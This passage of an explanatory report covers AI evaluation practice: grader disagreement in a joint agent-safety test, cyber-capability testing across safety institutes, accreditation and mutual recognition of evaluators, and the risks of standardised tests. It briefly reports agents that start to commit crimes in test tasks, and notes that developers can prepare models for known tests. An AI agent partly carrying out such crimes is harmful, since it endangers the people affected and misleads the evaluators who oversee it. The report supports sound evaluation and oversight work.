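- **Competence.** In some tasks, an agent failed if it couldn't use its tools properly, so a clumsy model could look unsafe. Agents failed to complete about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks in English.

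One model grader disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The model graders were usually more lenient. When an agent started to commit a crime and then paused to ask a question, the human graders failed it because it had partly complied, while some of the model graders passed it because it hadn't finished. In Mandarin, however, both model graders were stricter than the human graders. An evaluator who used only model graders could therefore rank the languages differently from one who used only human graders.

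Singapore ran the main tests for everyone on its own software, so the exercise shows a lot about grading and translation, but not whether nine institutes working separately would have run the same test the same way.

The cybersecurity part came closer to that. The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia each tested two open models, Model E and Model F. They used two sets of hacking challenges, the difficult Cybench and the easier Intercode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens and a fixed temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Each institute then changed one thing at a time.

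The set of challenges affected the results most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. Raising the temperature worsened Model E's performance but not Model F's, perhaps because other settings limited how random Model F's output could become. Using the same temperature therefore didn't mean that both models were tested by the same procedure.

On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Two evaluators who each gave it one try at any of these tasks could get different results without either making a mistake.

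The results on token budgets seem to conflict with OpenAI's playbook. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failures on Cybench, but doubling its budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. Newer models on the UK's cyber range were still improving at 100 million tokens. The most likely explanation is that Model E kept repeating itself, while later models could make use of the extra tokens. If an institute had set 2.5 million tokens as the standard budget in 2025, it would have been enough for the models tested then but too low for their successors.

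### Accepting another authority's findings

A foreign regulator may refuse to use an evaluator's results even if the evaluator follows every good practice. Tlaie and Farrell wrote in 2025 that outside assessment of AI had no universally recognised framework, unlike nuclear energy, where international guidelines help national regulators coordinate. They propose that national authorities, such as the AI safety institutes, certify or accredit evaluators, and that countries agree on common rules for access and data sharing.

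Accreditation means that an independent body checks an evaluator's competence once, so that each company or regulator doesn't have to. An accrediting body would learn more from testing candidates than from checking their qualifications and paperwork. It could give them a model with a hidden flaw that the body already knows about and see who finds it, as researchers do in auditing games. Medical laboratories take similar tests with samples whose contents the organisers already know.

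One institute may get a version of a model without safeguards while another gets only the public product. A common access agreement could entitle both to the same checkpoint, with the same controls and the same number of days to test it. It could also let them discuss their results, which separate confidentiality agreements with the developer might forbid.

The July 2026 guidance from the network of institutes should also make evaluations easier to compare, but agreeing on good practice doesn't oblige any government to accept another's conclusions. AISI expects the network's next guidance to focus particularly on agents.

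OECD countries have agreed to accept each other's chemical safety data if the laboratory tests meet agreed standards, but each country makes its own decision about the risk. A similar agreement for AI would let a European regulator use a British institute's transcripts and scores without adopting Britain's view of how much risk is tolerable. The institute would have to share the transcripts, though, which developers' confidentiality terms often prevent.

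The purpose of a test also limits who should accept its results. In a letter to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguished testing during development from conformity assessment, which checks whether a product meets a stated requirement. An evaluator helping engineers find faults can stop once it has found enough for them to work on, while one checking compliance has to cover the whole requirement. A regulator that accepted the first kind of result as proof of compliance would be relying on a test that wasn't designed to cover the whole requirement.

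The Forum also wants testing guidance for general-purpose AI to go through the international standards bodies, so that it is consistent worldwide. Its members would save time if one test satisfied several governments. Because evaluators are scarce, this would help everyone, but it would also mean fewer independent evaluations of each model.

Mutual recognition can also spread mistakes. If countries accept one another's accredited evaluators, a developer can choose the country with the most lenient ones. A mistake spread this way under Europe's earlier medical device rules, when a German certifier's approval of the quality system at PIP, a French breast implant maker, allowed the company to sell throughout the European Union. In 2010, French inspectors found that PIP was using unapproved silicone. Countries that recognise each other's AI evaluations would need the right to reopen a finding,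 and some would occasionally have to use it.

### Should everyone run the same tests?

One argument against standardisation is that evaluators who use the same test share its blind spots. Suppose three evaluators each have a one-in-five chance of missing a danger. If their tests are independent, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If they use the same test, all three will miss it 20 per cent of the time, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look well established.

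Different methods also help evaluators find faults in the tests themselves. In the joint exercise, the shared instructions asked the model graders to work out whether each task was malicious, although the testers already knew the answer. The French institute noticed this and tried a version that asked instead whether the agent's tools had failed.

A standard test is also easier to game, because a developer has to prepare its model for only one test. A library of 200 ready-made evaluations saves evaluators a lot of work, but developers can use it to see what many evaluators are likely to run.

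Tests also become outdated quickly. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, and GPT-6 nearly solved it using the provider adapter on 2 September, 161 days later. International standards usually take years to write, so a standard that named particular tests could be obsolete before it took effect.

Supporters of common standards can reply that all three objections apply to uniform tests, not to a common way of reporting results. Every Eval Ever is good evidence for this. It accepts incomplete records, adds fields for new kinds of test without rewriting old records, and keeps conflicting results side by side. Both LLaMA scores are in the database, with details that show why they differ. A shared reporting form doesn't help developers predict the test questions, and it stays useful after a model gets every question right.

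But the reply has weaknesses. A form can influence which tests people run, because evaluators may prefer tests that fit its fields, which currently suit a single model answering in text. Different groups are also creating different forms. OpenEval has proposed a schema built around individual test questions, and *Evaluation Cards* combines information about benchmarks, models and test runs in another kind of record. The teams can translate between them, as Batzner and colleagues are already doing with other collections, but each translation may lose details. Evaluators also leave awkward fields empty when forms are voluntary, as the database's missing settings show.

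A common form's most serious weakness is that it makes different tests readable without making their scores comparable. If one evaluator reports 60 per cent on its private cyber tasks and another reports 35 per cent on its own, readers can't tell, even from perfect records, whether the second set of tasks was harder or the second evaluator drew out less of the model's ability.

A small set of shared tasks would help. If both evaluators also ran the same 60 tasks and the model solved 30 for each of them, the private tasks probably differ in difficulty. If it solved 30 for one and 15 for the other, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 300 times. In that case, the evaluators should compare their harnesses, budgets and checkpoints before debating the model's capabilities.

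Evaluators can therefore use different tests in a common form, but comparing their results also requires them to run some of the same tasks. These shared tasks would leak and become too easy, like any others. Evaluators could replace a few at a time and run the old and new tasks together on the same models, so that a change in the test wouldn't be mistaken for a change in AI. METR did something similar when it retested models as it moved its time-horizon work to Inspect.
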